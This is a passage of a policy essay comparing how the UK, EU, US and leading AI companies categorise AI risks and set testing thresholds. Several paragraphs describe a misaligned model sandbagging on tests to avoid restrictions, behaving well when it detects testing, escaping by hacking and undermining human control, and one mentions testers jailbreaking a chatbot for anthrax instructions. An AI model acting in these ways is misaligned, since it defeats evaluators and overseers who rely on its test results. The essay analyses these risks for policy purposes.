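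The institute kept working on misalignment after its name changed, although all of Kyle's examples involve people misusing AI. A ministerial statement that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In July 2025 the UK government announced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research, led by the institute. The institute's research agenda of that year has separate strands for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, alignment, and controlling models that might not be aligned. The renaming therefore seems to have affected work on present harms much more than the balance between misuse and misalignment.

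The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but its future budget is harder to establish. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provides another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. That £500 million must cover testing of the most advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. As with Coefficient Giving's AI total, the published figure isn't broken down by pathway.

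### The EU Code and the companies' policies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
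- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A conscientious developer could include power concentration among these, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The leading companies list similar risks. Anthropic's 2026 policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated AI research. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. It also has a more exploratory section on models that could undermine human control.

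| Institution | Misaligned AI | AI-made pathogen | Arms race | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit | Loss of control | Misuse | None | None |
| EU Code | Loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | None | Partly, under manipulation |
| Anthropic | Sabotage; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons | None | Some controls on insiders, but no threshold |
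| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Undermining human control; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | None | Partly, under manipulation |

Some of these matches are rough. OpenAI's self-improvement category covers how much a model could speed up AI research, not whether it has goals of its own. OpenAI lists more direct warning signs, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests, as subjects for further research.

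The EU Code, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also give cyberattacks their own category, although hacking is not one of the four pathways. Hacking ability is relatively easy to test, and it contributes to several of the pathways. A misaligned system might hack its way out of a company's computers, and a rival state might steal a model's weights.

AI companies agree less about manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. The 2026 International AI Safety Report instead uses three categories, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* summarises as misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as mass job losses.

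### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Company policies differ in detail, but for biological weapons they usually work like this:

1. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a weapon.
2. Staff test each new model for it. They might ask the model to solve laboratory problems, or compare how well novices plan the work with and without its help.
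3. If the model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company applies safeguards that it chose in advance, such as filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection for the weights.
4. Staff try to defeat the safeguards, and the company releases the model if they hold up well enough.

Anthropic activated its biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the new model had crossed the threshold, although it hadn't established that the model had done so.

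The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives an example of the last step. Four experts at the AI Security Institute tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to keep trying.

None of this shows whether a model is misaligned, because a pathogen test measures what a model can do when people try hard to get its best performance. Testing for misalignment requires predicting what the model will do when nobody has asked for anything harmful and it detects no monitoring. A model with extensive knowledge of viruses could still reliably do what its developers intend, while one with no knowledge of biology could sabotage the software it was supposed to check.

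The tests also fail for different reasons. A pathogen test usually fails because the testers didn't draw out all of the model's relevant knowledge, and they can often fix this with more time and better prompts. Extra effort may not fix a misalignment test if the model can tell that it is being tested, because its good behaviour proves very little. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on the pathogen test to avoid restrictions, so a company that hasn't checked for misalignment can't fully trust its pathogen results.

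Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by testing whether a model is able to undermine human control without anyone noticing. If it isn't, its intentions matter less. But this reassurance will disappear as models become more capable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A company that finds a dangerous ability involving pathogens can respond with filters and security it has already tested, but if it detects misalignment, it might have no reliable remedy.

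### Why races and power concentration are missing

The gaps in the table don't mean that experts consider these risks minor. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, competitive dynamics had an average expected severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities. Power centralisation was also among the five most severe of the 24 risks.

A better explanation is that both depend more on how developers and states behave than on what a model can do. Two governments might use the same model, with the same test scores, one to find tax fraud and the other to find dissidents. To judge the risk of a coup, an assessor would need to know who can give the model orders, and whether anyone with the power to stop them would find out. Company testers can't learn this by asking the model questions. They could test whether a model has been secretly trained to be loyal to one person, but even a model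 without hidden loyalties will help whoever legitimately controls it.

A race is even harder to detect by testing, because it is a relationship between several developers or countries. Company policies mention competition mainly as a reason to relax their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but companies could all meet them and still gradually become less careful.

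The institutions that write the categories also have a conflict of interest. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave developers and governance bodies most of the responsibility for managing AI risks. This works reasonably well for pathogens, because neither companies nor governments want terrorists to have a virus. For power concentration, it means asking executives and ministers to limit their own power. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out many of the systems that matter most in an arms race or a coup.

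Other institutions address some of these risks. Courts and legislatures restrain governments, competition authorities restrain companies, and diplomats negotiate arms control. Strengthening these institutions might be better than adding a "power concentration" test to a company's safety policy. The danger is that AI regulators assume these institutions are dealing with the problem, while courts and competition authorities assume that anything involving advanced AI is the regulators' job.

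### The American framework of 2026

The US government chose a single, narrow category, cyber capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, officials measure models' cyber capabilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

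Taken literally, the order would exclude a specialised tool for designing viruses unless the tool was also good at hacking. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the best general-purpose models are usually good at many things, and officials could look for other dangers once they had access. But outsiders can't check this, because the administration hasn't published the framework it reportedly completed in early August. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders don't know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

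The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the controls a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks after the controls began, the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so. The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

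Conner also wrote the analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump. In it, Conner argues that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but is mainly concerned about what a president could do with such a power in secret. In one hypothetical example, an administration gives the Republican Party early access to the best models before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. In another, a president blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

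The analysis contains no evidence that either has happened. But the examples show why a conflict between pathways can be hard to see when looking at only one category of risk. Government control over releases may reduce the danger from hackers but increase the danger of concentrated power, and the order's tests measure only hacking. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies challenge restrictions in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule those restrictions. These rules would apply to the government, whose conduct creates the risk of concentrated power.

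### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has recently returned to one broad aim. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
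- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worries most that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute reported in its letter that this was already partly under way. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". If self-improving AI would make every other danger grow faster, it is reasonable to ask governments for a commitment that isn't tied to any single danger.

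A single principle is also easier to negotiate, for much the same reason that the 2023 statement was easy to sign. The guardrails are more useful than the statement for anyone who has to act on them. Incident reporting and independent checks could help against several pathways. The institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

However, "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator whose AI followed every order would satisfy the principle. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which would rule out a dictator's control, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, so negotiators may drop that part. None of the guardrails mentions arms races either. An agreement that bound all the leading developers would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but only if the United States and China joined and could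 verify each other's compliance.

Independent checking also depends on access to the models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the British institute test their new models, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit one within a month. Conner leaves open whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British standard for independent evaluation could fail even if it is well written.

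Burnham's domestic plans, announced on the same day, are much more specific. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible, he promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a water company met that deadline than to decide whether it kept "human control over AI".

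### Clear tests, but no view of the total

The 24-hour rule shows the main advantage of splitting the risks. A specific category lets a regulator choose a test, hire people who understand it and decide in advance what happens if a model fails. Biologists can work on pathogens while security experts work on hacking, and a company can't excuse a failure in one category by pointing to good results in another. Companies have made their most concrete commitments on biological weapons, probably because the harm is easy to describe and the tests are relatively mature.

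The disadvantage is that every category can look acceptable while the total does not. Suppose six developers each accept a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of four categories. If all 24 chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21 percent.

Shared causes would probably make the real figure lower. But none of the six companies would have broken its own policy, and none would be responsible for calculating the total.

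The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to judge whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. This would catch a model that was slightly below the limit in all four categories, but not the combined risk from six developers whose models were each barely acceptable.

Categories also tend to reflect whatever alarmed people most recently. Executive Order 14409 came after a model with remarkable hacking skills, and it measures only hacking, much as American disaster planners concentrated on terrorism before Hurricane Katrina. Longer lists help only up to a point. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from a review that sorted 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Nobody could write a threshold for each of those risks, and trying would create many more boundaries between categories where problems could be missed.

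Governments are better placed than companies to consider the total risk, because they can compare developers and make rules about races and the use of power. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could in principle ask for one estimate covering every pathway and every developer. But the committee's task is to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and a government that hopes to benefit from the technology may be reluctant to publish that estimate.
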